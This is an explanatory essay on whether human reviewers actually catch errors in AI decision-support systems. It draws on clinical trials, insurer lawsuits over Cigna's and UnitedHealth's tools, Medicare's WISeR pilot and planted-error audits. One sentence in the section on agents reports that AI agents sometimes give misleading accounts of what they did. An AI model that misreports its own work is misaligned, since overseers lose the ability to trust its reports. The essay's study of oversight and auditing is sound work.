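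Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite research linking long use of automation to weaker critical thinking and vigilance, and note that beginners who work with AI may never learn the skills needed to supervise it. This evidence is less direct than the evidence for automation bias. For example, they cite an early finding that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity, but that doesn't establish that they would miss a mistake. Skills also fade over months or years, so a 75-minute trial can't measure the loss.

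The people whom AI helps most may be the least able to tell when it is wrong. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a language model helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases, but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. A hospital that saved money by using such a tool to manage with fewer specialists would later have fewer people who could catch its errors.

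Aviation has partly addressed this problem. The Straits Times notes that airline pilots learn how their automation can fail and sometimes fly by hand to keep up their skills. A hospital could likewise have radiologists read some scans without the software. Because this practice takes paid time, a buyer who is told that reviewers "retain their expertise" can ask how many cases those reviewers handled unaided last month.

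### What it costs to disagree

A reviewer may also notice an error but leave it uncorrected because correcting it would be bad for her. Managers of Poland's employment advisers discouraged overrides, and Robodebt's staff had targets for the number of notices. An insurer could create similar pressure by setting its staff a target for how closely they follow the software's estimates.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. They recruited 1,411 people who worked in personnel or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs of job or loan applicants. Some decided alone, some had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and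 nationality, and some had advice from a model that strongly favoured men and somewhat favoured Germans. The last group was as likely to follow its model as others were to follow the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The fair model reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because people overrode it to suit their own preferences. In later interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override a model.

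Following the discriminatory model may have been a sensible way for the professionals to earn money, because they earned more if the applicants they chose performed well, and that model was more accurate than the fair one in the researchers' checks. But many real employers also pay for results and ask for fairness, and a vendor can't assume that reviewers will put fairness first.

The risk of blame can give a reviewer a reason to follow the software or to question it. A loan officer who overrides the software has to explain herself if the borrower defaults, whereas one who follows it can say she did what the system recommended. But if the software is wrong, the officer who followed it may be blamed because she signed the decision. In 2019, Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a passage that The Straits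 Times quotes, she wrote that the human in a complex automated system may be the component that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system malfunctions.

A radiologist who signs a hundred AI-drafted reports a day is responsible for each of them, even though the hospital set the pace and the vendor built the tool. When a vendor says that customers "retain full control", it is also assigning them the blame for errors. This may be fair if the customer's staff have the time and authority to exercise that control, but otherwise the promise of human oversight protects the vendor and leaves the reviewer to take the blame.

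### When checking means doing the work again

A reviewer can check a risk score against the file much more easily than a page of analysis. Suppose a detective asks a language model to summarise forty witness statements. The summary may leave out the one witness who saw a second car, even if every sentence in it is true. To discover this, the detective would have to read the forty statements, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

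In a preprint about policing, *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) argue that open-ended text undermines the usual ways of making AI safe. With older systems, developers defined correct output in advance, so people could count errors. Open-ended text has no such standard. Its facts can be right while its reasoning, emphasis or selection is misleading. If that is so, a vendor of drafting software can't give a meaningful detection rate without first saying which errors it is counting. It could count invented citations or omitted witnesses, for instance, but not summaries that give the wrong impression.

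Agents add more steps, and a mistake in one can carry over into the next. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). In the other 18% of tasks, the final report may still look sensible because it follows logically from an earlier mistake. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agents also produce plans, messages and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them, and sometimes give misleading accounts of what they did.

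Reviewers take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed automated tests. But Relins and Birks cite 2025 research that found code passing such tests was often still unfit for use.

Asking for human judgement at a few important points probably makes more sense than asking at every step. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual requests, so they seem to engage more with plans. However, a plan is also easier to disagree with, and the agent may not keep to it. Anthropic has made its automated check the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest adding deliberate pauses at such points, rotating reviewers before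 they tire, and training them to recognise fatigue.

### Does requiring a reviewer make matters worse?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that a reviewer can be present and still miss errors. He surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight and found two flaws. First, people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. Second, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because a government can answer any objection to an algorithm by pointing to the person who reviews it. This creates a false sense of security and can let vendors and agencies escape responsibility for the harm.

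He proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead. At the benefits office, this would mean testing officers on the software's mistakes before the software affects anyone's rent, instead of every quarter afterwards.

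One reply to Green is that reviewers do add value. Much of the evidence for this is about something else, however. Trials usually ask whether AI makes doctors more accurate, and it often does. To find out whether doctors make the AI safer, we have to compare the two together with the AI alone. Chanda and colleagues do not make this comparison for their 736 decisions, but we can work it out from the counts they give:

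| | Doctor's final answer right | Doctor's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

The doctors corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors (34%) and rejected 67 of its 644 right answers (10%). They did much better with CORA than without it, but their review introduced more errors than it removed. They ended up with 128 wrong answers, and would have had 92 if they had accepted all of CORA's answers.

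Other trials had similar results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. In 2026, Everett and colleagues likewise did not find that doctors with AI automatically outperformed the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis covered 106 experiments, most of them with older systems. It found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them tended to produce gains where the people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better.

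Reviewers help most where they know something the software doesn't. With a written exam question, a doctor has no information that the software lacks, but in a clinic she can examine the patient, ask about a symptom that nobody recorded, or notice that the file belongs to someone else. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases, which fits this pattern, although the study didn't measure errors. A vendor who promises useful review should be able to say what its reviewers will know that the software doesn't.

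Another reply is that deployers can improve oversight instead of abandoning it. In a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, three of six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 contained deliberate errors. Some of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly range from about 1 to 14 points. The signal is itself AI advice, so it would presumably be green for a mistake that all the models share.

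Extra information on the screen doesn't always help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment in which a quarter of the AI's advice was wrong, richer interfaces changed how often people followed the advice but not how well they told good advice from bad. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the format of an explanation made a large difference in radiology, yet neither a standard answer nor a list of possible diagnoses significantly improved accuracy compared with no advice. So a vendor that advertises "explainable" recommendations should have tested its own interface with some wrong recommendations included. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) also suggests changes outside the screen, such as clear rules for overriding the AI and feedback to reviewers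 on their decisions.

These findings are a stronger reply to Green's claim that people can't do the job than to his demand for evidence. If a traffic light helps and a richer screen doesn't, someone has to test each arrangement to find out whether it helps. The harder problem for his proposal is timing, because reviewers' performance depends on their workload and incentives, which an agency can't fully reproduce before it starts using the system. A pilot with real caseloads would be more convincing than a laboratory study, but approval would have to lapse if the caseload later doubled.

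Finally, there are reasons to have a person decide even if she doesn't reduce errors. *Better Together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with preventing bias. Someone who loses her housing benefit can ask a named officer for reasons, explain circumstances the form didn't cover, and appeal against a decision that somebody has to defend. These things are worth having, though an accuracy test wouldn't measure them. But the officer can provide them only if she has the power to change the decision. If the office keeps her mainly for this purpose, it should say so and find another safeguard against the software's mistakes.

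## Reading the records of real decisions

A deployer that has used decision support for a few months usually has records that can help show whether its reviewers actually examine cases. They show how many cases each reviewer closed, how often reviewers changed the software's output and how many people appealed. The software may also have logged how long each case was open. These records are easy to collect, and they come from ordinary work instead of a test that reviewers might notice. But deployers keep them for billing, staffing and compliance, and it is easy to read too much into them.

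| Record | What it can prove | What it only suggests | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Nobody read the file, if the time is too short for reading | Somebody read it, if the time is long | Leave files open |
| Cases per reviewer | The most time a reviewer can have had per case, on average | How carefully she used it | Count staff who mostly do other work |
| Override rate | Reviewers can disagree and sometimes do | They catch errors | Change trivial details, or set a quota |
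| Reasons given | The reviewer used a template, if hundreds are identical | She considered the case, if they are specific | Let software write specific reasons |
| Staff targets | What managers ask for | How far staff comply | Put the pressure on by word of mouth |
| Appeals and reversals | Somebody later changed particular decisions | How many decisions were wrong | Make appeals difficult |

Many such records have become public in American health insurance. Insurers there often require prior authorization, which means they will pay for a treatment only if the doctor gets their approval beforehand. They also refuse some claims after treatment. Three of the largest insurers, Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana, are defending lawsuits that accuse them of leaving such decisions to software. The evidence includes the plaintiffs' unproven allegations, internal documents that journalists obtained, and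 findings by federal investigators.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

Cigna's PxDx process, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", picks out bills where the treatment doesn't match the diagnosis under preset criteria. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had used it to deny over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica figures cited in InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

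At that rate, the 300,000 denials took 100 hours, or two and a half weeks' work for one doctor. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* reports that a single medical director reportedly denied 60,000 claims in a month, which would have taken her 20 hours at the same rate. If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims, the work would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months.

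If these figures are right, the doctors cannot have read the patients' medical records. The denials could still have been right. For example, if a plan covers a blood test only for certain diagnoses and the bill lists a different one, the patient's records might add nothing, unless the clinic had entered the wrong diagnosis code or there were grounds for an exception.

The average also doesn't prove that nobody checked anything. The plaintiffs' *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that PxDx lets doctors deny payment "in batches of hundreds or thousands at a time". A doctor who spent ten minutes checking that a rule was right for a batch of 500 claims would also average 1.2 seconds per claim. That would be oversight of the rule, and it might be good oversight. But the plaintiffs say Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and a patient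 would reasonably take that to mean her own care.

Cigna calls ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and says the lawsuits misunderstand how PxDx works. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* quotes the company describing the process as an "industry-standard review" similar to one that Medicare's administrators have long used. Cigna also says that three of the plaintiffs' denials didn't go through PxDx. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits using it to speed up payment for common, cheap tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

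The court has dismissed all the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, and one type of claim for all six. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026). Under a timetable that both sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), Cigna has until January 2027 to oppose the request. The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027. Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, which suggests how hard it is for an outsider to see records that the company could summarise quickly.

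A buyer who asks for review times should ask for the distribution as well as the average. An average of five minutes could mean five minutes for every case, or ten minutes for half the cases and none for the rest. Even the distribution can mislead, because a reviewer may have read the file in another program before opening the case. Caseloads are harder to disguise because outsiders can check them with arithmetic.

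Written reasons are weaker evidence of human review than they used to be. If a letter said that the patient could walk only ten metres on 3 March, a person must have found that in the file. Now a language model can find it and write the sentence, so a specific reason shows that the fact was in the file, but not that the reviewer knew it. Identical reasons are still a warning sign, though they may have an innocent explanation, such as many patients failing the same simple rule.

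### What an override rate of 2% means

Vendors and deployers sometimes cite their override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change or reject, as evidence that reviewers are paying attention. Suppose the rate is 2%. If the system is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers override exactly those, they catch every error. If the system is wrong in 10% of cases, they catch at most a fifth of its errors. And if it is wrong in 2% of cases but reviewers override a different 2%, they catch nothing and double the number of errors.

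As before, let *e* be the error rate, *d* the share of errors corrected and *f* the share of correct outputs wrongly changed. The override rate is then

*r* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*.

The deployer's log gives only *r*. Anyone who also knows *e* can calculate that the detection rate *d* is at most *r*/*e*, but it may be far lower.

To estimate the rest, the deployer can have independent experts decide a sample of past cases again without seeing what the software or the reviewer decided. Suppose reviewers handled 10,000 cases and changed 200 outputs. The experts look at all 200 and agree with 150 of the changes. They also look at a random 400 of the 9,800 accepted outputs and find 20 of them wrong, or 5%, which suggests that about 490 of all the accepted outputs were wrong. The system therefore made about 640 errors, of which reviewers caught 150, or 23%. With a sample of this size, the true detection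 rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 32%, but even 32% would be too low to meet a promise of 80%.

The experts have to look at accepted outputs as well as changed ones. A deployer that audits only its overrides will learn whether reviewers were right to disagree, and nothing about the errors they let through. (Planting known errors in the queue is another way to measure detection, and avoids having to search for rare mistakes.)

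Comparing reviewers with one another takes even less work. If a deployer assigns cases at random, every reviewer gets roughly the same share of wrong outputs. If one officer then changes 0.1% of a few thousand outputs and her colleague changes 6%, they can't both be doing the job well, although the figures alone don't show which of them is doing it badly. The comparison is much less useful if one officer gets the difficult cases.

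Changes in the override rate over time are also ambiguous. If the rate drops from 6% to 1% in a year, the software may have improved, or the reviewers may have stopped checking. Requiring a minimum rate makes matters worse, because reviewers who are short of overrides can change correct outputs to meet it.

### A target of staying within 1%

The suit against UnitedHealth concerns nH Predict, a tool from its subsidiary naviHealth. It compares a patient with about six million others in a database to estimate how many days of care the patient should need after a hospital stay. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter strongly critical of insurers, describes the case of the lead plaintiff, Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealthcare stopped paying for his rehabilitation after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died.

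When the suit began in November 2023, UnitedHealth told reporters that the tool is not used to make coverage determinations and serves as a guide to the help a patient may need. But internal naviHealth documents reportedly set a 2023 target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the length the tool projected. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, staff who missed the target risked discipline.

Both things could be true. A doctor may formally decide when coverage ends, under Medicare's rules, while the staff who prepare the case know which date their managers want. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for judgement. If it applied to the average over many patients, staff could let one stay run five days longer if others ended early. That leaves more room but still ties the total to the software's projection.

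A buyer or court could learn more by comparing projected and actual stays in cases where the treating doctor asked for more time than the tool projected. If coverage nearly always ended on the projected day even in those cases, the tool was in effect setting the length of stay, whatever its official purpose. Close agreement across all cases wouldn't prove this, because an accurate tool would produce it too.

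Some of that evidence may come out in court. In February 2025 a federal judge let claims proceed that UnitedHealth had broken its contractual promises about how it would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to disclose how it built nH Predict, whether it designed the tool to replace doctors, and what savings it expected from buying naviHealth. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that the case was moving towards a decision on class certification, and that Humana, which also used nH Predict, faces a class action on nearly identical facts. The target appears in reported documents, but the claim that it led UnitedHealth to refuse necessary care is still an allegation.

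### Why a 90% reversal rate is not a 90% error rate

The complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that they won about 90% of their appeals. Widely shared posts present that 90% as nH Predict's error rate.

Suppose an insurer stops paying for 100,000 patients, 200 of them (0.2%) appeal, and 180 of the appeals succeed. If we count each successful appeal as an error and each failed one as a correct denial, we still don't know how many of the 99,800 unappealed denials were wrong. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.18%, if none of them were wrong, to 99.98%, if all of them were. In general, if a share *a* of patients appeal and a share *v* of appeals succeed, the error rate lies between *av* and *av* + (1 − *a*).

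Patients who appeal probably have stronger cases than those who don't, so 90% is probably too high for the whole group. But many people who would have won may be too ill to appeal, or may not know they can. A reversal also doesn't always mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence at the time. The doctor may have since sent a missing document, the patient may have got worse, or the insurer may have given in because a dispute would cost more than another week of care.

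Official figures are more informative because more patients in them appealed. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) examined 19 companies that run Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. In June 2024 these companies refused 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* gives the inspector general's appeal figures for three kinds of care. The last column is the product of the other two.

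| Care requested | Denials that patients appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Share of all denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term acute care hospital | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Appeal success rates range from 36% to 95%, but the shares of all denials that insurers reversed are much closer together. We can't tell from the success rates alone whether the nursing-facility denials were far worse than the others, because that depends mostly on the 82% that nobody appealed. If those patients would have won even a quarter as often as the ones who appealed, more than a third of the nursing-facility denials were wrong. HHS OIG concludes only that some patients were initially refused necessary care and that the reversals raise concerns about the denials nobody appealed.

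The same review found that naviHealth handled half of the nursing-facility requests and refused 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's denials on appeal. For UnitedHealth's own plans the figure was 99.7%, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's. These are findings, so they carry more weight than the complaint's numbers. But they don't confirm the complaint's 90% figure, because they concern insurers' refusals to approve admission, and the Lokken suit concerns stays that insurers cut short. A high reversal rate also doesn't show whether a person or a program made the original mistake.

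Insurers have considerable control over this record. In these figures, they were reversing their own decisions, so an insurer that rejected every appeal would have had a lower reversal rate, and looked better, than one that admitted its mistakes. Decisions by an outside body are better evidence. An insurer could also profit from denying claims and then reversing every denial that is appealed, as long as few people appeal.

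Much of what insurers publish is too coarse for this kind of analysis. Since March 2026, Medicare Advantage plans and several other kinds of insurer have had to post their approval rates, denial rates and response times every year, but only as combined figures for all medical services (KFF, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*). An insurer that refuses most requests for rehabilitation and approves nearly everything else can still report a high overall approval rate. HHS OIG recommends that Medicare's administrators regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it.

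### The cases that reach the clinician

"A clinician signs every denial" can be true even when software determines who risks a denial. Suppose an insurer's software approves 700 of 1,000 requests automatically and sends the other 300 to a doctor. The doctor decides all 300, so no patient is denied coverage without her signature. But she never sees the 700, so the software alone has chosen which patients face delay and possible refusal. She also knows that every request she reviews has already failed a check, which may well make her more likely to refuse it.

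The insurer can change the result without changing the doctor's instructions. If it makes the software stricter, so that 500 requests reach her instead of 300, she has 40% less time for each. Her decisions may then get worse, even though the promise about her signature is still true. Cigna describes something similar in its account of PxDx, a process that both speeds up payment and helps determine which claims Cigna doesn't pay.

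This kind of routing isn't necessarily bad, since it gives most patients a quick approval and saves doctors' time for doubtful cases. An insurer might argue that the only errors that escape human review are wrongful approvals, which cost the insurer money but don't harm the patient. That is true only if every request the software doesn't approve reaches a doctor promptly. Requests can also sit in a queue, go back to the clinic for a missing form, or expire. A patient who never gets treated because of a lost form has in practice been refused treatment, but the records contain no denial for a doctor to sign.

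To check for this, a buyer needs to know how many requests took each path and how long each path took. This includes requests that the software approved, sent to a clinician, returned or left waiting. The buyer should then audit a random sample that includes cases from every path. Auditing only signed denials would miss whatever the software did earlier.

### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, is in effect testing such a promise. Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorization, but in January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, introduced it for 13 services in six states under a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. The services, which CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, include skin substitutes and steroid injections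 for back pain. In each state, one technology company reviews the requests with the help of AI. These companies also employ or engage the clinicians who do the human review, so they are responsible for that review as well as the software.

CMS promises on its website that "appropriately licensed clinicians" determine all recommendations for non-payment (quoted in Mondaq, 2026). The promise specifies who reviews and which cases they review, but not how long a review takes or how often clinicians disagree with the software.

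CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) sets more detailed rules for vendors. Before refusing a request, a vendor must have a clinician conduct a medical review and confirm that the request fails Medicare's criteria. The guide's next paragraph also allows vendors to refuse requests that contain technical errors or are otherwise insufficient, but doesn't specify whether a clinician must look at those. Vendors can dismiss a request without any medical review if, for example, the billing information is invalid. Doctors may resubmit requests as often as they like and ask to speak to a clinician with relevant expertise, and patients keep their usual rights of appeal.

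Texas shows how hard it is to tell when a clinician gets involved. The state's vendor, Cohere Health, says its technology is "never used to deny care but rather to automate approvals", as quoted in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. About 62% of requests in Texas are approved on first submission, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that the figure rises to 84% after a physician's review, but cautions that the numbers cover one state and a short period.

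If both figures describe the same requests, physicians approved 22 of every 38 that didn't get through at first, or 58%. Those physicians were clearly not rubber-stamping the initial decisions. But the published percentages don't show whether the software had merely held these requests for a physician or a clinician had already confirmed each refusal, as the promise requires. In the first case, the human review worked as intended, though it added some delay. In the second, another review reversed more than half of the first clinicians' decisions.

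#### Paying vendors for denials

CMS pays the vendors for denials that stand. For each one, it takes the average Medicare spending on that service in the area (*B*), deducts the share that Medicare was already refusing before the pilot (*D*), and pays the vendor a quarter of the rest, adjusted by a quality multiplier (*Q*):

payment = 0.25 × *B* × (1 − *D*) × *Q*.

*Q* is 100% for vendors with high quality scores and 90% for those with the lowest. Suppose a service costs Medicare $2,000 and Medicare was already refusing 10% of claims for it. The vendor then earns $450 for a denial if it has a high quality score, $405 if it has one of the lowest, and nothing for an approval.

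CMS doesn't pay for a denial if the vendor approves the request on resubmission within 120 days, and it takes back the payment if a patient later wins an appeal. This weakens the incentive to deny wrongly but doesn't remove it, because a vendor with a high score still earns $225 on average from a denial with an even chance of reversal, before the cost of handling it. As with nH Predict, the vendor makes its money from denials that nobody contests. Vendors must also exempt doctors who get approval for at least 90% of their requests, and CMS pays nothing for requests from exempt doctors, which gives vendors another reason not to approve too many.

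CMS, by contrast, believes that vendors have an incentive to decide correctly the first time, and says it will monitor denials, cut payments to vendors that fall short and remove them if necessary, according to DLA Piper (2026). But HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* quotes a document in which CMS's own actuary reportedly warned that vendors would have "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". The payment formula makes the actuary's worry understandable, though such an incentive doesn't prove that any particular vendor denied too many claims.

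#### What came out through a lawsuit

Much of the public evidence about WISeR exists because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for its records in March 2026. EFF had asked for the vendors' contracts, any tests of their software's accuracy and bias, and any audits of the programme. In June 2026, members of Congress complained in a letter that CMS "has not yet released comprehensive data" on the pilot (Rep. DelBene's office, 2026). They also asked when CMS would share the findings of its first WISeR audit, according to Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

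The records EFF (2026) released include contracts, internal status reports and complaints from doctors. They show that two vendors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS expects an answer within three days, but vendors often missed that deadline, and one request waited 83 days. In Ohio, the vendor Innovaccer told CMS shortly before the launch that its software was not ready, and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. As long as it did so, there were no denials in Ohio, which made the promise that clinicians decide every denial true there by default.

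EFF opposes the way WISeR uses AI and chose what to highlight, but the records are the government's own. They also show that CMS supervised the vendors to some extent. It required a corrective plan from Virtix, and in the first three months it sent requests for information or for corrective plans to at least four of the six vendors, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. EFF's account includes no figures for how long clinicians spend on a denial or how often they overrule the software.

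The delays may partly reflect staffing. When a company has too few reviewers for its cases, it can give each case very little time, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, or let the queue grow. According to a report from Sen. Cantwell's office, one Washington hospital system reported waiting 15 to 20 days for approvals that used to take one to three. However, technical failures caused at least some of the delays, so a long wait doesn't prove that a clinician was reading carefully or that there were too few clinicians.

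Neprash and Barnett compared the pilot's six states with the rest of the country from January to June 2026. Spinal steroid injections fell by 15.0% and the other services by 19.5%, relative to earlier levels, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). Neprash said the researchers could not yet tell whether the declines were avoided waste, as CMS could argue, or withheld care, as its critics could.

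CMS could find out by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of each vendor's denials, especially those that no doctor resubmitted and no patient appealed. It could publish the results beside the clinicians' review times and the share of the software's recommendations they rejected. The uncontested denials matter most because they are the ones CMS pays the vendors for, and appeals never test them.

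## Testing reviewers with planted errors

In a planted-error test, the tester puts outputs known to be wrong into the reviewers' normal queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. This avoids most of the work of having experts re-examine old decisions, because those experts spend most of their time on outputs that were right.

Many airports already test their baggage screeners like this. Every so often, the X-ray system adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. The screener learns whether she spotted it, and the airport records her hit rate, the share of these fictional threats that she detected. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that many airports apply an EU rule that sets a minimum hit rate. A screener who falls below it has to retrain and pass a test before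 she can screen bags again.

### How to run one

The benefits office in the earlier example could test its officers this way. It would first decide which errors to include. Suppose the software recommends stopping someone's housing benefit because it mistook a one-off payment for a monthly wage. An officer can find that error if the bank statement is in the file. If the claimant never sent the statement, the recommendation is just as wrong, but including it in the test would mean marking officers down for missing something they couldn't know.

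The office also has to decide in advance what counts as catching a planted error. An officer who asks for another document hasn't corrected anything yet, and one who restores the benefit for an unrelated reason has overridden the software without noticing its mistake.

Next, the office needs cases where the software's recommendation is wrong and the right answer is agreed. Two experienced officers who aren't taking the test could decide each case separately, and the office would drop any case on which they disagreed. The errors should resemble those the software makes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which tested an AI reviewer instead of a person, planted wrong figures in financial drafts, such as ones from an earlier period, from another company, or with digits swapped. Such figures look plausible until someone checks them against the source, whereas a rent of €90,000 a month is obviously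 wrong.

Planted errors can come from past appeals and audits, but somebody noticed those mistakes, so they are probably easier to spot than average. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) partly solved this problem for breast screening by including among its test cases mammograms that radiologists had read as normal a year or two before a cancer diagnosis, but in which an expert could see the tumour in retrospect.

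Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service. They gave the images invented names and patient numbers. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, and none reported recognising a test image. The researchers revealed that a case was a test only when a radiologist tried to file a final abnormal report on it, and they kept all the test readings out of official records.

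Tests on real people's current cases are harder to keep harmless. The office could alter the recommendation on a live claim, and no officer could tell it from a genuine one. But if an officer accepted it, the claimant would lose their rent money unless the office held back every test decision until the tester had corrected it. A hospital couldn't responsibly alter live results from its head-scan tool, because a false "normal" would leave a bleeding patient waiting. Old cases under new names are safer, but the office would still have to keep them out of its payment statistics and any data the vendor uses to train the software.

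The tester should count false overrides as well as catches, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch every error. So the office should also plant cases where the recommendation is right, as Evans and colleagues did with their 50 normal mammograms.

Finally, it should report the results by type of error. Suppose it plants 200 errors of four kinds:

| Planted error | Planted | Caught | Detection rate |
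|---|---|---|---|
| Income figure copied wrongly | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| Another person's document in the file | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Right facts, wrong rule | 50 | 27 | 54% |
| Relevant document overlooked | 50 | 12 | 24% |
| Total | 200 | 124 | 62% |

If the tester had planted only the first two kinds of error, the officers would have scored 85% and met the office's 80% target. But if 60% of the software's real mistakes are overlooked documents, 20% are wrong rules and the first two kinds make up 10% each, officers catch only about 42% of them. The office needs the expert re-examination of ordinary cases to learn the real mix, so planted errors can't fully replace that re-examination.

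A test with planted errors can easily leave out a kind that matters. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, gave 99 professional airport screeners a simulated bomb detector that highlighted suspicious areas of a bag. Some screeners got false alarms on harmless bags. Others got them on the wrong part of bags that contained a gun or knife, and this second group missed about eight percentage points more of the knives. Both groups found bombs about equally well, so a test that planted only bombs would not have revealed the problem. A hospital might likewise plant a scan in which the tool highlights a harmless spot and the radiologist must find a fracture elsewhere.

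### Keeping the errors rare

In the breast-screening study, radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers, or 30%, during their normal work. About 1% of the mammograms they read in that period showed cancer, including the planted ones. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 images, half of which showed cancer, in one sitting and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

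The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the second, the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on them. But as Evans and colleagues argue, that should have made them less careful, if anything.

Laboratory studies also show that people miss more targets when targets are rare. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cite an artificial baggage search in which people were four times as likely to miss a target when 1% of bags contained one as when half did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people who rarely find anything look at fewer objects in each image, decide faster that nothing is there, and raise fewer false alarms. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found the same problem in trained screeners.

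A test in which a quarter or half of the outputs are wrong, as in many published experiments with doctors, will therefore tend to make reviewers look better than they are. It may also change how they work. Chen and Howe tried to keep searchers alert by adding so many known targets that 44% of images contained one. Their volunteers, who weren't radiologists, found more simulated tumours under this system but also raised more false alarms, and there was no convincing evidence that they had become better at telling whether a tumour was present.

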